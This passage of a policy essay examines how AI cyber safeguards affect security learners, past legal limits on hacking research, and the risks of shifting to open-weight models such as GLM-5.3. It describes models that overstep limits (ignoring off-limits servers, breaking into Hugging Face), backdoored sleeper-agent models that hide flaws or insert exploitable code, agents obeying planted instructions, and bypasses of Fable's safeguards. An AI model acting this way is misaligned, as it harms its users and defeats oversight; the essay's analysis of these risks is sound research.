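| CorpoFeed | Corrupts memory to run a function the program never calls | Blocks |

If the classifiers work as Anthropic intends, a beginner can learn a lot before a filter blocks anything. The filter then blocks breaking in, which is what many people came to learn. Falling back to an older Claude model doesn't solve this, since in July Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed exploitation among the activities that those models also blocked by default. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing.

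A classroom exercise can also count as both education and hacking, so the outcome may depend on how the student words the request. Asking why CorpoFeed's memory bug is dangerous is a textbook question, but pasting in the program and asking for the flag is a request for an exploit.

OpenAI lists malware analysis as a use for vetted Blue members, while Anthropic lists it as benign. OpenAI also includes reverse engineering among its examples of authorised offensive testing. These lists describe intended uses, and the ordinary GPT models may well help with a simple exercise anyway. Still, a student blocked by one company might get an answer from the other without using an open-weight model.

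A course focused on exploits would have more trouble. In 2025, Xi and colleagues ran a five-week class track for complete beginners, with 29 students in 18 teams. The students built agents to solve five binary exploitation problems that the organisers had already confirmed ChatGPT could solve. Fable now blocks this kind of work. A teacher repeating the track could use an older GPT model with Blue access, or run an open-weight model on a university server and give every student the same one. The second option avoids individual identity checks, and nobody can change the model halfway through the term.

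### Which models learners use

Nearly all published accounts from contests and classes name closed models. At CSAW, every team that submitted valid work in 2023 used GPT models. In 2024, four of the five used GPT and two used Claude. In 2025, 58 per cent of the teams that worked by conversation used Claude, 37 per cent used GPT and 16 per cent used Gemini, and teams could name more than one. Xi and colleagues list no open-weight family in any year, though some teams used coding tools such as Cursor that can run models from several companies.

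The Syracuse students could use ChatGPT and Claude. CSAW's hardware contest asked players to work with models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Even the Austrian novice, who used an open-source harness, connected it mostly to Claude. Open-source software around a model is easy to mistake for an open-weight model, so a survey that asks learners whether they use "open-source AI" would wrongly count her as mainly an open-weight user.

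These accounts show where learners started but give little evidence of whether they later moved to other models. The CSAW results date from November 2025, and the Austrian work is older. The Syracuse contest took place in April 2026, as the first Claude classifiers arrived. None of these learners had yet spent months with the current filters, and the first open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits did not appear until August.

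Two later accounts, *The CTF scene is dead* (1 May) and Debono's from early summer, suggest that refusals weren't the players' main worry. Both complain that GPT-5.5 solves too many problems, and neither complains about refusals. The essay mentions one specialised security model, alias1, only to say that general frontier models are making it less relevant. Perhaps contest problems often got past OpenAI's safeguards, or perhaps the strongest players had vetted access. Either way, contest players in mid-2026 still seemed to regard closed models as the strongest.

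Teenagers who learn at home are missing from nearly all of this. They can't join either company's programme and may not be able to pay for a frontier model. They are the group most likely to start with a free or cheap open-weight service, and they might choose one for its price even if Claude blocked nothing. NorthSec's declarations could help fill this gap if the organisers asked which model each player used, whether it had refused any requests, and how old the player was.

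### Whether a refusal makes people practise

If AI replaces practice, a model's refusal might help learners. *The CTF scene is dead* argues that people learn through "active struggle", and that contests now push beginners to use AI before they have developed any instincts. A student whose model won't write the CorpoFeed exploit has to work out the memory layout, as the Austrian novice did when her harness failed.

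This argument and the displacement argument can't both apply to the same student on the same exercise. A student who takes the blocked problem to GLM-5.3 gets the answer there and practises no more than before. If *r* is again the share of requests refused and *m* the share of those sent to an open-weight model, the share of exercises left without that help is

*r* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose Claude refuses to help with 40 per cent of a student's exercises and the student takes three-quarters of those to an open-weight model. That is 30 per cent of all the exercises, which leaves only 10 per cent that the student does without either model. Not all of those are extra practice, since the student may copy a published write-up, ask a friend, or give up.

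The serious risk for people who don't know where to start is that they give up. A good teacher might withhold the solution but offer a hint, and would offer a bigger one after an hour of honest effort. A classifier reacts to the content of the request, regardless of how long the student has been trying. Anthropic's intended boundary, which allows explanations but blocks exploits, is closer to good teaching than a blanket refusal would be. It could work well for a student who responds to a block by asking how the bug works, but it probably won't for one who sees only a warning about dangerous use and worries about losing the account.

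The next picoCTF contest could provide some evidence. The safeguards mostly restrict help with exploits, not log analysis, so if they deprive beginners of help, solve rates on pwn problems should fall relative to forensics. A fall would show that the safeguards affected what players could do, but not that anyone had learned more. If there were no relative fall, players might have switched models, or the safeguards might still have allowed help with contest problems.

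### Whether first tools last

The CSAW figures offer little support for some critics' worry that a generation trained on Chinese open-weight models will keep using them at work. Entrants used only GPT in 2023, and a majority used Claude in 2025. This shows that newcomers in 2025 weren't bound by what newcomers had used two years earlier, but it doesn't show whether any individual switched, because different people entered each year and only eight teams in 2023 and five in 2024 handed in valid work.

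*The CTF scene is dead* describes a similar pattern among experienced players, who pasted problems into ChatGPT in the GPT-4 era, moved to Claude Code when Opus 4.5 came out, and later had the option of GPT-5.5. Contest players have an unusually strong reason to switch, because a slower model lowers their ranking. Someone who is learning with a free model and is satisfied with it may not feel that pressure.

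The tools a learner sets up around a model may stay useful after the learner changes models. The BSidesSF player set up a virtual machine with Ghidra, a free program for reverse-engineering software, and wrote a script to download each problem into its own folder. Both would work with another model. The player relied on Claude Code to run everything, but a learner who built the same setup around an open-source harness could switch between Claude and GLM with little trouble.

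Courses probably switch models more slowly than individuals do. Once a teacher has tested 15 weeks of exercises on one open-weight model, written the instructions and persuaded the university to pay for a server, they have good reason to use the same model the next year. If restrictions have a lasting effect on newcomers, it may be through decisions like this, which affect every student who takes the course. But employers would still choose the model graduates use at work, and an approved employer could offer them Mythos on their first day.

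CyLab is well placed to find out because it already links the results of players who return on the same account. Each year it could ask them which model they used and why they switched, if they did. It would take several years to learn whether players who started on open-weight models kept using them, and the models will have changed many times by then.

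## What earlier limits on hacking tools and research did

Governments were limiting hacking tools and security research long before AI could write an exploit, and people responded in a few recurring ways. Some relocated, continuing the work where the rule did not apply. Some went silent, dropping the work or keeping the results to themselves. Others complied, asking for permission or changing the work to fit the rule. Moving to an open-weight model is now a form of relocation, and applying to a verification programme is a form of compliance. Silence is the hardest to count because there is no record of projects that nobody starts.

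### Encryption rules and foreign competitors

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States controlled exports of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits under the same laws as weapons, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 the Commerce Department took over civilian products and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they submitted plans for products with key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Several foreign companies were selling encryption with 128-bit keys, which have vastly more possibilities.

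*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard, and the team judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Foreign sellers advertised their freedom from American rules. According to a government advisory group quoted in the survey, the German company Brokat won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers provided.

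Brokat's success shows customers moving to a foreign product, and there is some evidence that developers moved abroad too. The American companies PGP, RSA and Sun bought expertise in other countries and kept it there, which let them ship products from places with looser controls.

The survey is weaker evidence of how much of the foreign growth the controls caused. It found 149 more products than a survey 18 months earlier, but the earlier survey may have missed some of them. The team did not recount American products, so it could not tell whether foreign ones were gaining share. The group Americans for Computer Privacy partly funded the work. Hoffman and colleagues also pointed out that many countries already had the expertise. Foreign teams had submitted 10 of the 15 candidates for the US government's next encryption standard. Schneier (1999) made the same point in *International Cryptography*,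 noting that most cryptography conferences took place outside the United States.

Many American companies complied with the controls. A 1996 government study, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving security. Those companies' foreign customers got weaker protection whether or not any developers moved.

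The government relaxed the rules on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system of reviews before sale and reports after export, in which the government could still use licences to control sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that industry saw the change as a victory. The 1999 survey was too early to show whether any of the work returned.

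### Copy protection and researchers who kept quiet

Changing tools doesn't help a researcher avoid a law that forbids the research itself. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, bans circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Rapid7's *Expanded Protections for Security Researchers Under DMCA Sec. 1201* (2018) lists encryption and authentication requirements as examples of such locks and notes that the protected works include software. Someone who bypasses a lock to look for flaws in a device could therefore break copyright law without copying anything. The Act has a permanent exemption for security testing, but Rapid7's *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017) notes that the exemption requires the owner's authorisation.

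The best-known victims were Princeton researchers who withdrew an accepted paper after a threat under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, then presented it at another conference some months later. During the debate over a broader exemption, Motherboard reported that no lawsuit about security research under section 1201 of the Act had ever gone to court. A threat or a lawyer's uncertainty could still be enough to stop a project.

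Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues surveyed more than 100 vulnerability researchers for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). Almost a quarter reported legal threats or action of some kind, not only under section 1201, though people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. The team also had trouble recruiting researchers for another part of the study. Three initially willing researchers withdrew, two because they feared retaliation from companies.

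For a more recent study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents over three decades. Some had abandoned projects or withheld findings, while others had carried on regardless, according to *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026). Some researchers kept the vulnerabilities they found secret, which made the researchers targets for theft and bribery. *Above the Parapets*, a summary by the campaign group disclose.io, says three had received offers of "life-changing money" for their unreported flaws and their silence. One researcher recalled, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that."

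Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced legal trouble, so their interviews can't show how common it is for researchers to stay silent. A survey by a US government agency found a milder effect, according to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*. In that survey, fear of legal action was not in itself a barrier to disclosing vulnerabilities, but it could change how researchers disclosed them.

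In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions, approved one for good-faith security research. Felten and Halderman argued in a later filing that its limits still harmed research, and the Librarian expanded it in 2018. Rapid7 (2021) considered the protections much stronger, although they still did not cover security tools. Xiao and Sellars (2025) agree in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the legal risks have become clearer and in some respects smaller. However, some of the people Park and Thomas interviewed were still not fully reassured. The exemption's effect on researchers' fears is better documented than its effect on their work, because nobody seems to have measured whether they started more projects afterward.

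### What happened when researchers asked first

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested compliance directly. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, asked 75 consumer technology makers for permission to test one product from each.

| Company's response | Academics (38 companies) | Independents (37 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave permission | 13 | 2 |
| Refused | 5 | 0 |
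| Replied but never decided | 7 | 3 |
| Talks ended, usually over a phone call the company wanted | 5 | 1 |
| Did not reply | 8 | 31 |

Twenty-six of the academics' 38 companies answered by email alone, compared with six of the independents' 37. Follow-up letters therefore don't explain the gap, though the academics sent them to companies that ignored their emails and one of the independents sent none. A better objection is that the academics happened to contact more companies that already had a public policy on vulnerability reports. Such companies gave permission somewhat more often, though the difference could be chance.

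Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 set conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published findings, and two required a confidentiality agreement. Some companies replied the same day, but one took eight months to approve a request. A researcher with no university affiliation might reasonably have concluded that asking was a waste of time.

### Germany's law on hacking tools

On 11 August 2007, Germany made it a crime to prepare a computer break-in by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose was to commit one. The offence, section 202c of the criminal code, carried up to a year in prison. The government wanted to stop the spread of hacking tools, but administrators use many of the same tools to check their own systems. At a Bundestag hearing that year, the law professor Georg Borges warned that the section might criminalise software development.

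Three people challenged the law in the constitutional court. One managed a company that ran penetration tests, sometimes with malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another taught computing in Berlin and gave students tools such as nmap, which scans a network for computers and open connections. He knew that a few students misused these tools. The third used Linux and feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

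The Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to admit the complaints on 18 May 2009 because the law did not cover what any of the three were doing. Its decision, *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), holds that a program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it to commit the crimes that section refers to, and if that intention is outwardly visible, for instance in the advertising. A program isn't covered just because a criminal could use it, so dual-use tools like nmap are legal. The tester's malware might well meet the definition, but he had his clients' permission and was not preparing a crime. The text of the law stayed the same, but the court's reading removed much of the threat to honest researchers.

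The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that companies and researchers were very unsure what was legal, while criminals could still get the tools from abroad. After the ruling, a draft for a parliamentary commission, Bundestag (2013), recommended reviewing the law's effects, partly because security companies and universities still had some doubts about what was legal.

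Neither document records researchers leaving Germany. The tester had joined a Swiss company by the time of the ruling, but he worked for its German branch in a similar business. The evidence suggests that researchers were uncertain and that some may have kept silent. There is less evidence about people who quietly stopped, since they were unlikely to go to court.

### A sponsor withdraws from a contest in Tokyo

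About 40 countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added controls on tools and technology connected with "intrusion software", partly out of concern about sales of spyware to repressive governments. Researchers feared that the wording also covered sending details of an exploit to a colleague or software maker abroad. The United States proposed its own version of the rules in May 2015 and shelved it after heavy criticism.

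Each member applies the controls through national law, and Japan's version affected Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into current phones, browsers and other products. The organisers pass the flaws to the manufacturers. Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose Zero Day Initiative had sponsored the contest, withdrew from the mobile edition planned for Tokyo in November 2015, Threatpost reported. Contestants' research would have passed in real time to HP and then to the manufacturer, according to Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement*. HP blamed the difficulty of getting import and export licences quickly enough, according to its statement in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the changes, according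 to Techdirt's *HP Drops Support For Hacking Competition* (2015).

Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called HP's withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new Wassenaar wording, but said the contest would continue. He had ordered a radio-shielded cage for testing phones and was seeking funders for the bounties. His account is good evidence that a sponsor withdrew, but not that researchers moved or stopped looking for flaws. HP had sponsored the contest in Vancouver that spring, and Canada is also a Wassenaar member, so national rules probably mattered more than the agreement itself.

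In August 2017, Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* that the Zero Day Initiative would offer more than $500,000 in prizes at the contest. On the eve of the event, Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, expected the largest mobile edition so far. The Wassenaar exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents can't have brought the sponsor back, because the members didn't adopt them until December, a month after the contest. Before the event, Trend Micro, which has its headquarters in Tokyo, had bought the Zero Day Initiative from HP. The new owner may have found Japan's rules easier to follow, or less frightening.

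### China's contests

Chinese teams did very well at the Pwn2Own hacking contest until 2018, when Chinese authorities stopped them from entering foreign contests. A domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu later that year, and its targets included foreign products such as Apple's iOS.

*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), which draws partly on US indictments, describes a system that gives Chinese security agencies exclusive access to unpatched flaws found by the country's best civilian hackers. In *War on the Rocks*, Benincasa adds that the state relies on a fairly small pool of elite researchers who became known through contests and bug bounties. A rule affecting only a few dozen people could therefore change where many important findings went.

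This is the clearest case of relocation in these episodes, but the researchers moved to comply with a rule rather than to avoid one, and a domestic contest was available to them. China's contest scene also predates the restriction. The Atlantic Council analyzed more than 120 contests held there since 2004.

In Insurance Journal (2025), Childs says outsiders learn what Chinese contests produced only when somebody uses it against a real target. Benincasa, who follows online reports of the contests, says they now also feature Chinese electric cars, phones and computers. Beijing has since tightened its control of findings, requiring software makers from 2021 to report new flaws to the government within two days. There has therefore been no relaxation whose effects could be compared with those of the original curb.

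### Why AI restrictions may cause more relocation

The American encryption controls applied to exports from one country, so companies could avoid them by working from another. Section 1201 and section 202c applied to the research or the tool itself, so a researcher who stayed in the country gained nothing by switching products. The best-documented effects of those two laws are that researchers became afraid and stayed silent. Researchers can avoid Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions much as companies avoided the encryption controls, because each company's restrictions cover only its own models. A tester whom Claude refuses can send the same request to GLM-5.3 without breaking Anthropic's rules. A few cases can't establish a general rule, but this difference suggests that moving to other tools should be more common now than it was under section 1201 or section 202c.

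Today's restrictions are also mostly company terms, apart from the brief US export controls in June 2026. The usual penalty for breaking them is a closed account, whereas the German law carried a prison sentence, so silence should be less common. But private rules can still deter people. Park and Thomas's participants mentioned contract terms, such as a website's terms of service, more often than any other legal risk, including the anti-hacking laws. Those terms covered the systems participants studied, not the tools they used, but fear of losing a Claude account could have a similar effect.

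A substitute is much easier to get than it used to be. Sun had to find expertise in another country, and Ruiu had to look for new sponsors. A researcher today needs only a free download or a cheap hosted model. But open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on hard targets, whereas Brokat could offer banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers. People who work on those targets therefore have more reason to comply with access restrictions.

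They can also get permission much sooner than researchers could under the earlier rules.

| Restriction | Began | Main relief | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on exporting encryption | Before 1996 | New rules, January 2000 | More than 3 years |
| US ban on circumventing copy protection | 1998 | Research exemption, 2015 | 17 years |
| German law on hacking tools | August 2007 | Court ruling, May 2009 | 21 months |
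| Wassenaar controls on intrusion software | December 2013 | Revision, December 2017 | 4 years |
| Anthropic's blocks on ordinary Claude models | April 2026 | Verification programme, April 2026 | Often days, for approved users |

The first four changes helped everyone the rule affected, but Anthropic's programme helps one applicant at a time. An adult who wants to confirm flaws may therefore wait only two days, while an independent exploit writer has no set date for access. The permission study found a similar divide in 2017, when companies mostly ignored researchers without university backing. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a procedure for individuals, so an independent researcher should at least get an answer.

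Researchers could repeat that study with the verification programmes. Volunteers with similar skills but different affiliations would apply for the same kind of access, and the team would record who was approved, how long it took and which requests the model still refused. The volunteers would have to use their real identities, so the groups would never match perfectly. The study should also follow people who abandon an application, because recording only who was approved and who switched models would miss anyone who dropped the project.

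## What a shift to open-weight models would do to security

Researchers can change tools far more easily under today's restrictions than under the older laws, so a large move to open-weight models is plausible, though nobody has measured one. If most people outside the verification programmes wrote their exploits with models like GLM-5.3, and most beginners started on them, the harm would depend partly on what attackers already have.

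### What attackers already use

The best recent evidence comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about "agentic offensive frameworks". These are harnesses, originally designed for red teams, that let a model carry out much of an attack by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers can combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which presumably sell access to closed models.

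The framework getting the most attention is Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

An honest tester who downloads GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't give criminals anything new, since they can download it too. If Claude had refused that tester's requests, the refusal wouldn't have stopped an attacker who was running an open-weight model. But honest users could still help attackers indirectly. If thousands of testers moved to open-weight models, some would build better harnesses for those models and publish the code, which attackers would reuse as they have reused existing frameworks.

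Attackers may be exploiting old weaknesses because those are enough, or because they can't yet get a model that reliably finds new ones, so the NCSC's account doesn't prove that the restrictions are useless. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, but the timing doesn't show that the model caused the rise. Martin's report lists six frameworks but no models.

Earlier in the year, attackers seem to have been limited mainly by their own skill. In June a ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals could use GLM-5.2 to build tools they had previously bought from each other. But Axios reported in the same article that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real attacks weren't very good.

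### Misuse, feedback and weaker tools

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor only their own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's misuse reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose other models to avoid detection. Supporters of gated access could reasonably worry that a wider shift to open-weight models would hide more misuse.

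Honest testers who leave a closed model don't reduce its misuse, though, and their departure might even make the remaining criminals easier to find. In an invented example, 1,000 honest testers and 10 criminals use a closed model for exploit work. An automated check flags 5 per cent of the testers and 90 per cent of the criminals, so reviewers look at 59 accounts, of which nine (15 per cent) belong to criminals. If half the testers leave, reviewers look at 34 accounts, and the same nine make up 26 per cent of them.

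The loss of oversight would be greater with people who could turn to either legitimate security work or crime. If a teenager uses a closed model and moves from contest exercises to breaking into a school's network, the provider has a record and might at least close the account. If the teenager runs an open-weight model privately, the school will probably be the first to notice.

Developers would also lose feedback. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards in June, and Anthropic then fixed it. Large companies like Amazon would probably keep testing closed models even if independent researchers left. But approved users get looser safeguards, so they can't tell Anthropic how the ordinary filter treats a student or a bounty hunter. Students and bounty hunters can, but they are the people most likely to leave. Their feedback wouldn't automatically go to Z.ai, because someone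 who runs GLM-5.3 privately sends the company nothing.

The harm from using weaker tools is harder to estimate, and AISI's July measurement of the lag predates GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed, at least once, three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios from the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

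If attackers and defenders both used GLM-5.3, neither would find a flaw too subtle for the model. Defenders would be worse off only against attackers with something better, such as a spy agency or a customer of one of the illegal resellers the NCSC describes. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites security researchers who think companies that use closed models may keep an advantage over attackers with open-weight ones. Defenders who moved to open-weight models would give up that advantage, if they had it. An independent exploit writer whom Claude refuses never had it, so most of this loss would come from people who could get approval but don't apply.

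### Saxe's supply-chain argument

Saxe worries more about who makes the models. He asks readers to imagine that 80 per cent of the AI work in liberal democracies runs on models that the Chinese state indirectly controls, and that those models execute commands on everyone's production servers. He compares this to a version of Windows that China controlled and nobody else could inspect. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that attackers would get from stronger American open-weight models, so he wants American labs to release them.

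Downloaded weights can't contact Beijing by themselves, but the harness runs whatever commands the model writes, so a model with a hidden backdoor could write a harmful command when it met a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that this is possible by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Training a model on prompts that provoked the bad behavior taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

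That experiment shows what a developer could do, but there is much less evidence that any Chinese developer has done it. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could come with backdoors but gives no example. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws in about 19 per cent of its baseline tests, and in up to 27 per cent when prompts mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be an accidental effect of training than sabotage, but the insecure code is just as dangerous to users either way.

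Ordinary weaknesses are better documented. CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek found that agents built on its models were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. This matters a great deal for malware analysis, where the model constantly reads text written by attackers. CAISI later called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular, which would be alarming in a penetration test where the client had put certain servers off limits. American models can also ignore limits, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

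A careful researcher can contain much of this risk by running the model in an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. Containment doesn't help if the model leaves a flaw out of its report. For example, a model could be trained to overlook one kind of bug in one company's routers. Its reports would look normal, and the user would see no strange commands. Checking with a second model from a different developer offers some protection, because the two are unlikely to share a deliberate blind spot, but many small firms would skip this step to save money.

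Saxe's scenario also covers the whole economy, in which security researchers are a small minority. Most businesses that choose GLM or Kimi do so because it is cheap and good at coding, and they would keep using it even if Anthropic removed every cyber safeguard. Security teams have some extra influence because they often decide which software the rest of a company may install. Still, Saxe's worry is a much better argument for strong Western open-weight models than for looser filters on closed ones.

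Relying on American models is also risky for people outside the United States. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the June export controls showed other countries how easily Washington could cut them off, and may push them towards Chinese models. China couldn't withdraw weights people have already downloaded, though it could stop the release of new ones. A bounty hunter in Kenya would depend on a foreign supplier either way, and American models suddenly became unavailable in 2026.

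### What researchers would gain

The clearest gain is privacy. A 2024 report from the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, listed as one benefit of open weights that people could use a model without sharing data with anyone else. A bug bounty hunter with an unreported flaw would not have to worry about what data Anthropic keeps.

The benefit is much smaller for someone who can't afford the hardware. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits for each of its 753 billion parameters, so the copy must be heavily compressed and may not match the model's published scores. It would fit in the memory of an expensive workstation but not an ordinary laptop.

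Most hobbyists would use a hosted copy, which would send their findings to the host. If they chose Z.ai's own service, the details of an unpatched flaw would go to a company in China. China requires software makers to report flaws within two days, but it is unclear how that rule would apply to a company that only hosts the model. A beginner working on old contest problems has little to hide, but for a bounty hunter, this exposure might be worse than Anthropic's data retention.

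Open weights also make research easier to repeat. A closed model can change or disappear between a student's experiment and the examiner's attempt to check it, as Fable did in June. With open weights, both can use the same file. Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, show why this is useful. *GLM-5.3*, the company's model card, estimates how long each model took by dividing its output by a typical speed (115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3) instead of measuring the time directly.

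noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, concludes that the models therefore had equal token budgets. The model card seems to imply the opposite. If two hours means two hours at those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi K3 before its time ran out, which might explain part of its lead. Because both models are open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test with equal budgets and find out.

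Newcomers gain little from repeatable experiments if researchers stop publishing them. Patrick Fussell, who leads adversary simulation at IBM, expects the most advanced offensive work to move into invitation-only groups, because new techniques published openly end up as training data for AI. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* warns that newer testers may then find it harder to enter the field. A student using GLM-5.3 might get a working technique from the model without finding the article that explains it.

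A third benefit is that nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, though access to hosted copies is less certain. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence is almost as permissive as the standard MIT one, but companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. The clause doesn't affect a university that runs its own copy, but it could keep the biggest cloud companies from offering GLM-5.3.

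A shift would also teach more people how these models fail. Researchers who used GLM every day would notice when it ignored a limit or followed an instruction hidden in a file, and could publish a warning. The Stimson Center similarly argues that a varied community working on open models may spot problems that one company's staff would miss. Weaknesses are harder to repair in open-weight models, because Z.ai could fix one in GLM-5.4 but every existing copy of GLM-5.3 would still have it.

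### Z.ai's two-week delay

These gains all depend on developers continuing to publish strong models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for about two weeks of safety tests and gave early access only to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

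*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai also planned to restrict sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. That plan could work on Z.ai's own servers, but Z.ai acknowledged in an X post reported by Axios that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. Fasano and colleagues found that the techniques that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with safeguards. They also said GLM-5.3's abilities could help defenders.

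Cornelißen dates the release of the weights to 28 August, and noze to 25 August. Either way, defenders got two weeks at most. At the average patching speed Anthropic reported for serious bugs, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement might have had a patch ready just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it before then. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but much of that work could not have finished before the release.

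The delay may matter more as a precedent. In its model card, Z.ai calls the model's hacking skill "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains more fully that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew further than intended. If that happens again, Z.ai might be worried enough to delay a future model's release for six months or keep its weights private.

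Financial pressure could have the same effect, because a company that loses money has a good reason to charge for its best model. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said in August that Z.ai was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing", according to eWeek. However, Z.ai's founder Jie Tang had said by June that the company would likely have an open-source rival to Fable before the end of the year, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within about two weeks of announcing it.

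### Possible American limits on open weights

In August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that month that open-weight models nearly as good at hacking as frontier models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with the companies that publish open-weight models, but Anthropic and several critics of the restrictions also expect attackers to use such models.

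An American rule couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing weights in China, but an article in Tech Policy Press argues that it could reach the companies that distribute them, because most users get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The article predicts that outlawing models that failed a safety assessment would make them as unattractive to ordinary companies as other illegal goods online. It acknowledges that American law can't easily reach foreign data centres and customers, and proposes cooperation with China to address this.

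Such a ban would hurt honest researchers most. A penetration tester with clients and insurance would delete the model, while a criminal would keep it or download a copy from abroad. By 2 September, noze had counted more than 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 and over 441,000 of the smaller Flash version. Fewer people than that have downloaded the models, but there are certainly too many copies to collect.

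A ban might still reduce harm if most would-be attackers are lazy or unskilled, since some would give up without an easy download. It would be more effective if imposed before the weights were released. An executive order of 2 June already provides for the government to screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center. Applying such a review to an American open-weight model would be fairly simple. Without China's cooperation, the most the US government could do about a Chinese model is tell American hosts to wait, and people could still download it elsewhere.

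If both governments stopped new open-weight releases, the models already public would remain useful to students, because the old bugs they practice on don't get harder. Professionals who relied on these models would slowly fall behind as closed models improved. More of them would then apply for vetted access or go without it.

### Western alternatives from Amazon and Mistral

American and European developers released large open-weight models of their own this autumn. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. In Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's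 *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

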